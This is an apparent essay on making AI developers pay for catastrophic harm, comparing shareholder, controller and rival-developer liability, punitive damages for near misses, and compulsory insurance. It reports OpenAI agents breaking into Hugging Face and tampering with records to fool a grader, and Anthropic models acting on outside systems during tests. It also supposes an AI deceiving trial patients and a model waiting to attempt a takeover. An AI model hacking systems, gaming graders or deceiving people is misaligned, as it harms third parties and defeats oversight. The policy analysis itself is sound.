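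Ramakrishnan writes that some developers devote significant resources to preventing deceptive and other undesirable behaviour in their models, while others may not. He cites former OpenAI staff who criticised xAI's safety record. Developers may also provide fewer resources for safety than they promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in less than a year, and former staff told reporters that the team never got close to that share.

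None of these figures can show that developers spend too little. In Shavell's model, spending another $100 million on care to prevent a possible $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 10,000. For a $10 trillion disaster, 1 in 100,000 would be enough. Nobody can measure such small changes, so either 3% or 30% of a company's budget could be too little or too much to spend on safety, depending on the danger and how well the money works.

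A more useful kind of evidence is a cheap precaution that a company adopted only after an accident.

### When models broke into real systems

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to do well on a benchmark that often set impossible tasks, and they also tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services.

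Hugging Face had to deal with the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion itself, and that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and OpenAI announced five days after the disclosure that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the platform's users build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

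OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating the Hugging Face hack. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates that this cost between $4 million and $15 million, and gives about $7 million as the safest guess. OpenAI takes in $7 million of revenue in roughly an hour and a half. Some of the computing may also have come from its existing research budget.

Lawsuits may add to developers' costs. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September. The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, while OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI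 agents hacking again*). California filed its own suit in November. The outcome is hard to predict, and Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions on outside systems during tests. Anthropic had removed the models' normal cyber safeguards for these tests, and in one case an outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

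Both companies changed their practices within weeks. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, Fortune reports. It also paused some training, and the teams it had reassigned to security had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

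Developers made these changes before any court had ordered them to pay anything, which is good evidence that they respond to more than damages. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the hack to affect the price. If investors punished OpenAI, they did so too little to stop its valuation from rising. They valued it at more than $850 billion early in 2026, and by late in the year it was seeking a valuation of $1,250 billion.

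The same changes suggest that the companies had been taking too little care. Delangue, who runs the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Precautions look more obvious after an accident, but automatic alerts and a default block on internet traffic are not new ideas, and they cost very little compared with the value of these companies. The companies also made these changes after an accident that did little damage, and developers can't count on a mild warning before every kind of disaster. Amodei, who calls the economic damage from this accident minimal, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

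### Asking everyone to slow down

Executives have responded to these dangers by asking the whole industry to slow down. In July, employees of several developers published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several co-founders signed it. In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

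Anthropic also told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its tests show a need for more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, since a company that expects to lose business by slowing down alone has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic gave a similar explanation earlier in the year, when it replaced fixed limits in its safety policy with published risk reports and safety plans. It described a "collective action problem" in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

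In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A shared limit on the pace of development might help the leader keep its lead, which is a reason to be wary of rules that a leading developer writes, but Amodei could still be right about the danger.

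On 30 November Anthropic went further and slowed down on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, adding roughly $105 billion to a $1.5 trillion valuation. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but it is less clear that they were rewarding caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was very powerful.

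Amodei's announcement also gives a rough idea of how cautious a willing company will be when its rivals don't join it. He proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

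## Could shareholders, controllers or rival companies be made to pay the rest?

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait voluntarily and can drop it at any time. A law could put more lasting pressure on developers by making someone else pay the uncovered loss after a disaster. Legal scholars have proposed charging all the shareholders, the controller (the person or body that directs the company's decisions in practice) or rival developers.

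The earlier example of the fast release helps compare these proposals. The developer was worth $1,080 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $10,000 billion of harm, which would leave $8,920 billion uncovered. Its shareholders preferred the fast release at any risk below about 2.8%, but it was worthwhile for society only at a risk below 0.3%.

### A bill for every shareholder

If the uncovered loss is U, Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule, known as pro rata liability, means that someone who holds a fraction s of the shares owes

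s × U.

They give the example of a hotel fire that does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. An investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule for partnerships, the victims could demand the whole $200 million from that investor.

In the AI example, someone who owns 1% of the developer would lose shares worth $10.8 billion and owe another $89.2 billion, about 8.3 times the value of the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to cost shareholders more than about five times the company's value. They imagine an investor who has 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the ruined company and loses $25,000. In the AI example, the same investor would lose the $5,000 stake and owe another $41,300.

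That investor could pay, but many larger shareholders could not. A founder whose entire $10 billion fortune was in the company's shares would owe $83 billion and have nothing to pay it with. If Google held 13.4% of the developer, as it does of Anthropic, it would owe almost $1,200 billion, more than nine times the cash Alphabet had at the end of 2025. Google could sell some of its businesses, but the other shareholders would be selling assets at the same time, in a market the disaster had probably damaged. Much of the $8,920 billion would therefore never reach the victims.

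The rule could still change the company's decision. Shareholders gain $19.2 billion on average from speed. A 1% chance of a further bill cancels that gain if they expect to pay at least $1.92 trillion, about 22% of what they would owe. Hansmann and Kraakman expect managers to respond because a dangerous plan would lower the share price long before any disaster.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which shareholders owe the money. If liability fell on whoever held shares when a court gave judgment, shareholders with money would sell first. To charge those who held shares when the company did wrong, a court might have to work out when a model acquired a dangerous flaw during months of training. Hansmann and Kraakman propose charging whoever holds shares on the earliest of three dates: when victims sue, when managers learn that such claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without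 a successor. Anyone who bought later would owe nothing for that disaster, so the shares could go on trading. Staff who sold earlier, while the company was building the dangerous model, would also owe nothing.

### Would the shares move out of reach?

*The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest, 1992) objects that if shareholders were personally liable, shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors from whom no court could collect. Other investors would hold safer shares and use financial contracts to recreate their previous mix of risk and profit. The dangerous companies would have different owners but no more reason to take care.

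In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) responded to the four methods of escaping liability that they found in Grundfest's article. A company might sell bonds that convert into shares instead of selling shares, but a court could treat those bonds as shares. A bank might set up a fund to hold the shares and sell investors the profits without the liability, but a court could bill the fund's investors. American courts had little difficulty stopping similar schemes when bank shareholders had double liability. Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth pursuing, but Congress could put all the claims in one federal court and charge the costs of collection to anyone who refused to pay. Even so, LoPucki thinks that collecting from the owners of a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits.

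Foreign shareholders are the hardest case, because courts in their own countries may refuse to make them pay. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that in dangerous industries, at least 60% of a company's shareholders should be within reach of American courts, unless the company buys a very large amount of insurance. A frontier developer couldn't use that exception, because insurers don't sell nearly enough cover. They also suggest that the shareholders within reach could pay what the others owe. If 40% of the developer's shares were out of reach, the remaining shareholders would then owe almost 14 times the value of their stakes.

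Hansmann and Kraakman also doubted that many people with the money and skill to own a dangerous company would have little other wealth to lose and be willing to risk bankruptcy. They may be right about chemical plants, but an AI founder whose whole fortune is in the company nearly fits that description. Grundfest's objection seems strongest for private developers, which can choose their investors. It is weaker for a listed company like Anthropic, whose largest shareholders include Amazon and Google.

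### Double liability

A simpler reform would revive the double liability American bank shareholders once had. Each shareholder would owe at most the value of their stake. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in the nineteenth century many states also applied double or triple liability to other companies, which at first covered injuries as well as debts. Courts developed a procedure for issuing one judgment against all the shareholders. A shareholder in another state could then dispute only personal matters, such as how many shares they held.

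The banks' rule based liability on a share's face value. Modern shares often have a face value of a fraction of a cent, so a new law would have to use the market price, preferably averaged over a long period before the disaster. If it used a single day's price, the total that shareholders owed could change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a week, as Anthropic's value did after its listing.

In the AI example, double liability would raise at most $1,080 billion, or 12% of the uncovered loss. Google, with 13.4% of the shares, would owe at most $145 billion, a little more than Alphabet's profit in 2025. Someone with 2% of their savings in the developer would lose at most 4% of their savings. Most shareholders could pay these amounts, and they would have less reason than under pro rata liability to transfer their shares to someone who could not be made to pay. Cambridge Judge Business School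 describes a similar version of proportional liability, which adds a partial liability to the existing limit.

Double liability could cover all of a somewhat smaller disaster. If Anthropic caused $1,000 billion of harm and paid out its $250 billion in cash, its shareholders could cover the other $750 billion by paying half of what their shares were worth when the company was valued at $1,500 billion.

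Double liability wouldn't quite stop the fast release, though. Even if every shareholder paid in full, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 2.8% to 1.4%, which is still above the actual risk of 1%. Triple liability would lower it to 0.9%, so they would choose caution. But a legislature would have to choose the multiple without knowing how dangerous each company was. Double liability would also do little for the victims of a small developer such as Zhipu, whose shares were worth only $6.6 billion when it listed.

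### The people in control

LoPucki proposes a federal law that would make controllers liable for the torts of the businesses they control. Other shareholders would keep their limited liability, so they could still spread their money over many companies. Victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit.

The proposal builds on one by the law professor Nina Mendelson, who would have held shareholders liable if they had the capacity to control the company. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever actually controlled it, including people who own no shares. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if someone else had taken over before anyone was hurt. For example, a founder who controlled an AI company during a careless training run would still be liable if he left before it led to a disaster.

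Foreign controllers can be hard to sue in the United States. ECGI describes a case in which a Delaware court dismissed a minority shareholder's claims against the Canadian parent of a Delaware company, because the parent had done nothing in Delaware, or directed at it, that gave the court power over the parent. LoPucki would require controllers to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the country. Controllers that failed to pay a judgment would be barred from doing business there, and the government could impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that protected them.

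*Coerced Corporate Consent* (2026) argues that states can coerce some foreign companies into this kind of consent, and that courts should decide case by case whether a law requiring it violates due process. Congress may have more freedom than a state. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that brought two foreign bodies before American courts in terrorism cases. In practice, though, a ban works only on someone who still has business to lose. A bankrupt controller who owes trillions of dollars cannot pay enough to have the ban lifted, and a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights may not need to do business in America.

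Anthropic has no obvious controller. The founders have most of the votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. A court applying LoPucki's test would probably identify the founders as the controllers, unless the trustees had used their power to direct the company. Making the trustees liable would raise little money and might discourage anyone from serving. Amazon and Google could pay far more, but as non-voting shareholders they would probably owe nothing.

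The OpenAI Foundation looks more like a controller because it can remove every director. But a disaster that ruined OpenAI would also destroy most of the value of the foundation's stake. The rule would work much better against a rich parent with other businesses. If xAI caused a disaster, the victims could collect from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses without proving that SpaceX itself had been careless.

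The effect of controller liability on a founder depends on how much they own outside the company. If a founder with 2% of the developer in the example and $5 billion elsewhere considered only their average payoff, controller liability would lower the highest risk they would accept from 2.8% to only 2.3%. The real effect may well be larger, because controller liability would bankrupt a founder who would otherwise still be very rich after the company failed. However, Hansmann and Kraakman warn that managers who might owe far more than they own could resign or spend too much on safety, or that people with little to lose might take the job for a very high salary.

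The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, includes a narrower form of controller liability. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases models would also count as a developer, but passive investors, lenders and board members without that authority would not. A founder who ran the company would probably be liable even without fault, which goes well beyond present law on executives. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation would probably not be liable, because choosing directors isn't day-to-day management.

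*Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company's Torts* (Lo, 2025) proposes holding controlling shareholders liable only for torts that cause injury or death. Under that rule, the owners of computers destroyed by a worm would recover nothing from those shareholders.

### Pay that executives could lose

A milder approach is to hold back part of executives' pay for several years and cancel it if the company causes a disaster. British regulators introduced a similar requirement for senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Because the executives haven't received the money yet, nobody has to sue them or trace it abroad to recover it.

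The company should hold back cash rather than shares. A disaster that ruins the company makes its shares worthless anyway, so holding them back adds nothing to what the executive could lose. But it would take a lot of cash to outweigh the incentive from shares executives already own. An executive with $50 million in shares would gain about $1.4 million from a successful fast release. Judging by average outcomes alone, they would prefer caution only if they also stood to lose more than about $91 million in held-back cash.

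Holding back a smaller amount of pay might be enough to influence people who are afraid of losing their savings. It would make little difference to a founder with billions of dollars in shares, but it could affect the managers who run tests and approve releases. The company could also cancel the pay after a near miss, so executives would have reason to worry about losing it even if they didn't believe a very rare disaster would happen. The held-back pay would add almost nothing to victims' compensation, because $20 million from each of 100 executives would total $2 billion, or 0.02% of the harm in the example.

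### The other developers

Friedman proposes that when one frontier developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the associations through which American insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer would pay in proportion to its risk score. If four rivals had scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the uncovered loss was $100 billion, they would owe $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion.

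Friedman suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. He wants safer companies to owe less, but these figures mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would use more computing power and might owe more. The formula would have to include a more direct measure of how careful a developer is, such as the results of independent audits.

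This proposal would help most when a small developer causes the harm. If a company with $0.5 billion did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, its rivals would owe about $124.5 billion, and Alphabet alone had slightly more cash than that at the end of 2025. In the $10,000 billion example, rivals as rich as OpenAI, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta could pay only a small part of the bill at first, because those four companies held or had recently raised about $405 billion. Their combined market value is about $8,500 billion, but a disaster might reduce it by frightening customers away from all of them just when they had to pay. Companies that had been careful could then go bankrupt along with the one that caused the harm.

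The responsible company's own incentives depend on when its rivals have to pay. In Friedman's simplest version, they pay only after the company has used up everything it has. The most its shareholders can lose is therefore unchanged, so any extra care has to come from pressure by rivals.

The rivals would have good reason to apply it. A 1% chance of losing companies worth $8,500 billion costs their owners $85 billion on average, much more than the $19.2 billion the developer's shareholders gain from speed. Friedman expects rivals to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for audits and sharing tools that make models safer. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer more cover to companies that meet higher standards.

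It is less clear how the other developers would stop one that refused to cooperate. They cannot block its releases, or inspect its models without permission. They could expel it from their insurance scheme, but would still have to pay for its disasters. The proposal would probably need a regulator that could enforce the standards the developers agreed on.

Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company fails, since it might be close to a safety breakthrough or its staff might move to a less careful developer. This would create moral hazard, a temptation to take more risk because someone else bears the cost. If the developer in the example had to pay only the first $500 billion, its shareholders would accept a risk of up to 6%. Friedman would reduce the temptation by treating the rivals' payments as loans to the company and by restricting its access to government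 grants.

*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this worry. In its model, contestants who cheat share the fine with their managers. Sharing can reduce cheating if the expected fine is high enough, but if it is low, sharing never reduces cheating and can increase it. Rival AI companies are in a different position from managers, but an early trigger would also shift part of the penalty away from whoever chose the risk.

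Competition law is another difficulty, because a safety agreement between rivals might delay products or keep out new companies. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be lawful in America, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would be dangerous because large developers would have a commercial reason to want poorly funded competitors to close, as well as the legitimate reason that they would have to pay for those competitors' disasters.

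Foreign developers could weaken the scheme. If they stayed outside it, they would avoid its costs, and their victims would get nothing from it. If they joined, American companies would have to pay for disasters at laboratories they might not be able to inspect. Congress could require membership from any developer that sells to American customers, but that wouldn't cover developers that give their models away.

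The rivals also owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible developer liable. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely do so, the scheme will have little effect. A liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would protect the rivals as well as the developer that caused the harm.

### How much would each proposal add?

The table applies each proposal to the fast release. The last column gives the highest risk of disaster that the developer's ordinary shareholders would accept if they cared only about their average return and paid whatever they owed.

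| Proposal | Most it could add for victims | Whose behaviour it targets | Highest risk shareholders accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata liability | $8,920 billion owed, much of it impossible to collect | All shareholders | 0.3% |
| Double liability | $1,080 billion | All shareholders | 1.4% |
| Controller liability | $5 billion from the founder in the example, far more from a rich parent | Founders and parent companies | 2.8% |
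| Held-back pay | About $2 billion | Executives | 2.8% |
| Shared residual liability | $8,920 billion owed, about $405 billion of it readily available | Rival developers | 2.8% |

For a large listed developer, double or triple liability looks like the best of these options. It would raise far more than controller liability or held-back pay, most shareholders could afford it, and it would apply to Amazon and Google as shareholders. Shareholders without votes could influence the company only through its share price and its need for money, so holding back some executive pay as well would make sense. Controller liability would add most where a rich parent owns the developer. If a small independent developer caused the disaster, its shareholders and founders might have very little money between them, and only its rivals could pay for most of the harm.

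## Can the cost be charged before a disaster happens?

All the proposals in that table collect money after a disaster, when much of it may be gone. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes charging developers earlier, after a near miss. A developer would pay for the harm it did, plus punitive damages for the much larger harm it had risked.

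Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them. But the developer presumably expected the system to behave properly, and had no way of knowing that its failure would be so limited.

### Paying for a harm that did not happen

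Courts normally award punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness. The law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell have argued that these damages should instead make companies pay for all the harm they cause, even when some victims don't sue. If only one in ten victims sues, a company that compensates that one victim pays for a tenth of the harm, so the court should multiply the award by ten. Weil applies similar reasoning to disasters whose victims could never collect in full.

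Suppose a developer with $1,000 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with $10,000 billion of harm and a 10% chance of causing a near miss that costs someone $100 million. The developer would be unable to pay $9,000 billion of the disaster's harm, which at a 1% chance is an expected shortfall of $90 billion. Because the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award after one has to be $900 billion to cover that shortfall. The developer then expects to pay $90 billion for near misses and $10 billion for disasters, and the total of $100 billion equals the expected harm from the disaster.

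In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages in each injured person's case:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect for, here $90 billion. CP is what this person lost, $100 million. CT is the total harm of this kind that the developer should have expected, $10 million (10% of $100 million). CP divided by CT is ten, so the award is $900 billion if the last fraction equals one.

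Weil also suggests that a court could find CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done. In this example that would be a mistake, because CT would be $100 million, the award would fall to $90 billion, and the developer would pay only $9 billion on average. A court therefore has to estimate the chance of the near miss as well as the chance of the disaster.

The last fraction puts more of the charge on accidents that resemble the disaster. If precautions that halve a patient's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the accidents. Suppose a model sometimes deceives patients and sometimes misreads a dose, and both problems do equal harm. Making the model more honest would also make a catastrophe less likely, while fixing its dosing errors would barely reduce that risk. If EP is 1 for deception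 and 0.2 for dosing errors, the deception cases account for $75 billion of the $90 billion charge and the dosing cases for $15 billion.

A $900 billion award is far more than a plaintiff needs as compensation for a $100 million injury, and Weil would let the law direct part of the money to an AI safety fund.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

The award in this example is 9,000 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay $90 million for a risk that costs other people $90 billion.

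The Court has sometimes allowed much larger awards. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and noted that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt is outside the patients' lawsuit, so this rule looks like a bigger obstacle than the ratio of punitive to actual damages.

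Trout (2024) first objects, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that the idea is novel and would require a major change in doctrine affecting all of tort law. Weil largely agrees about the courts. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that judges are unlikely to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. But he replies that a state could remove the requirement by statute. The statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. This reasonably answers the objection about the ratio, but not the one about strangers. A legislature might do better to call the payment a penalty owed to the state, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

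### Guessing the odds

The award depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which experts dispute. If the jury puts that chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award falls from $900 billion to $90 billion. Weil would have the two sides call experts, who could use tests of the model. For each route to disaster, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. The jury would decide what a reasonable developer should have believed before the release, without giving too much weight to the near miss.

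Trout expects these estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from case to case. Weil answers that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But this assumes that developers can pay any award. Suppose juries are equally likely to put the chance at 0.2% or 1.8%, which average 1%. The awards would be $180 billion and $1,620 billion. A developer with only $1,000 billion would pay $590 billion on average instead of $900 billion, so even unbiased errors make the charge too low.

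In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that every policy for reducing AI risk requires some estimate of the risk. He told AXRP that writing safety rules takes even more knowledge, because the government also has to know which precautions to require. But a regulator can often work from a much rougher estimate than a jury can. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from the $50 million safety regime to the $200 million one is worthwhile for any disaster costing more than $37.5 billion. A regulator would therefore require the $200 million regime whether it expected the harm to be $100 billion or $1 trillion, while a jury would have to choose a figure.

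### When there is no warning

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his proposal fails for disasters that are unlikely to give a warning. He points out that developers will take care if they expect near misses, even if none happen. He also thinks that many dangerous systems would reveal the danger before causing a disaster. A model that scams people online to gather resources for a takeover might fail and be shut down, leaving victims who could sue. But a more capable model might wait until it was likely to succeed, and its developer would have little to fear from Weil's rule.

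The table shows how the charge changes with the chance of a near miss. The chance of disaster is always 1%, and the last column leaves out the small payments for the near misses themselves.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the developer could pay | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $450 billion | $1,000 billion | $90 billion |
| 10% | $900 billion | $1,000 billion | $90 billion |
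| 5% | $1,800 billion | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $9,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| None | no case to bring | $1,000 billion | nothing |

Weil designed the formula so that developers couldn't save money by preventing only the near misses. If a developer makes near misses rarer without making the disaster less likely, each award rises to compensate. This works between the first two rows. Below a 9% chance of a near miss, however, the award is more than the developer has, so preventing near misses starts to save it money. A developer that reduced the chance from 10% to 5% would save $40 billion on average while remaining just as dangerous. This arithmetic supports the worry Weil described to AXRP, that developers will remove the small accidents without solving the larger problem.

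The threshold is the ratio of the uncovered loss to the developer's resources. Here that ratio is nine, so near misses have to be at least nine times as likely as the disaster. For a developer with $0.5 billion, they would have to be almost 20,000 times as likely, which is impossible if the chance of disaster is 1%. Weil's rule therefore does almost nothing about the small developers that are least able to pay.

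Charging for near misses works better with large developers. After a near miss, a developer still has most of its customers, so its shares still have value and can help pay damages. A company like Anthropic, with $250 billion in cash and a market value of $1.5 trillion, could pay a $900 billion award by using its cash and covering the rest in shares. After a real disaster, those shares might be worthless.

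A developer facing such an award could still take new risks before the trial. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that expects a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" in the hope of earning enough to survive. A $1,000 billion developer that expects to owe $900 billion has only $100 billion left to lose. In the example of the fast release, this raises the risk its owners would accept from 2.8% to almost 17%.

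The developer might also hide the near miss or fight the case. Once a near miss has happened, spending an extra $1 billion on lawyers pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Trout suspects developers would find good legal teams a safer investment than safety research. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause. That could work for ordinary accidents, but it adds little deterrence when the original award would already take nearly everything the company has.

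Another problem is that developers who think their models are safe expect to pay nothing. Weil would require them to buy insurance, so that somebody more cautious also has to be convinced that the models are safe.

### Money or insurance before release

The simplest way to deal with companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause is to keep them out of the market. Shavell analysed such minimum-asset rules in 2005, along with compulsory liability insurance. The required amount can be less than the possible harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a little over $37.5 billion was enough to make a company choose the best safety regime.

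A minimum-asset rule can also exclude companies that ought to stay in the market. If a small developer's model would bring the public $5 billion in benefits and cost $400 million in precautions and expected harm, society loses by keeping it off the market. The rule would protect the richest developers from competition. And if the law required enough assets to cover a $10 trillion disaster, no developer would qualify.

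Compulsory insurance charges a company for the risk of a disaster before release, even though the disaster will probably never happen. A poorer company can stay in the market if it can afford the premium. Suppose Ramakrishnan's company, which has $5 billion, must insure the whole $200 billion. A fair premium would be $2 billion with the $10 million safety regime and $200 million with the $200 million one, so spending another $190 million on safety would save the company $1.8 billion in premiums.

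This depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium whatever the company does, and a fully insured company then has no reason to spend anything on safety. The chance of disaster would be 2%, twice what it was without insurance. The premium would also rise to $4 billion, so the company might decide not to release the model. Shavell likewise concludes that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and may make care worse when they can't.

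Trout writes that insurers can deal with this by inspecting a company, charging it more if it is careless, leaving it to pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover it. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. He thinks insurance could improve safety at frontier developers, where competition and overconfident founders make carelessness more likely, but only if lawmakers design the requirement well.

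Trout prefers a narrow mandate that covers a few large developers and only catastrophic losses. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would provide the cover. Without competitors, the insurer would not be tempted to win business with low prices, and it would not have to share the gains from its own safety research. The law would also bar developers from using "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because losses would still be paid from the developer's own money. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of this market, though it did not fund the research.

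Insurance can make a company more careful well before the cover is large enough to compensate everyone. Weil told AXRP that present policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. If Ramakrishnan's company bought that much cover from an insurer that could observe its care, the two would together have $15 billion at stake. The company would then choose the $50 million regime instead of the $10 million one. With $32.5 billion of cover, it would be at the threshold of choosing the best regime.

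But the original problem remains for losses above the policy's limit. With $10 billion of cover, the victims of a $200 billion disaster would still bear $185 billion of it. Neither the company nor the insurer would gain from limiting the damage unless they kept it below $15 billion. A $10 billion policy would add only 1% to the money available from a developer with $1,000 billion, so compulsory insurance on that scale would barely affect the largest companies' worst risks.

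Weil would combine insurance with licensing. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover accordingly, and the developer could release the model once an insurer agreed to provide that cover. He considers this a better test than a yes-or-no decision by officials. If the worst harm were a $10 trillion disaster, the requirement would amount to a ban, because insurers couldn't provide nearly enough cover. It might block even a model that was almost certainly safe. A one-in-a-billion chance of $10 trillion in harm costs only $10,000 on average, but an insurer would still have to pay $10 trillion if the disaster happened.

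A government could avoid this by providing the insurance itself and charging for it. In Trout's version, developers would pay a fee, based on a survey of experts, for each large training run. The fee would in effect be a levy on risky development.

### A cap modelled on nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes the American nuclear industry as its model for private insurance. It proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable.

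Nuclear insurers monitor safety as well as pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A separate mutual, which insures the owners for other losses, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout expects AI insurers to take on a similar role. They would start at a disadvantage, though, because engineers understand reactor failures much better than anyone understands model failures.

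The cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that victims lose little from it because insolvency already limits what a company can pay. If the law sets the cap well above that amount and requires insurance up to the cap, victims are better off. This is clearly true for a developer with $0.5 billion, whose victims could collect 400 times as much under a $200 billion cap with full insurance.

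A $200 billion cap on liability could protect the owners of a developer worth $1,000 billion. If the developer caused $10,000 billion of harm, its owners could lose everything under present law, but with the cap they would owe $200 billion and might keep the rest. In the example of the fast release, the highest risk they would accept would rise from 2.8% to 15%. The cap would make little difference if the disaster drove away the developer's customers and destroyed the business anyway. But a developer that kept its customers would keep $800 billion or more, while most of its victims' losses went unpaid.

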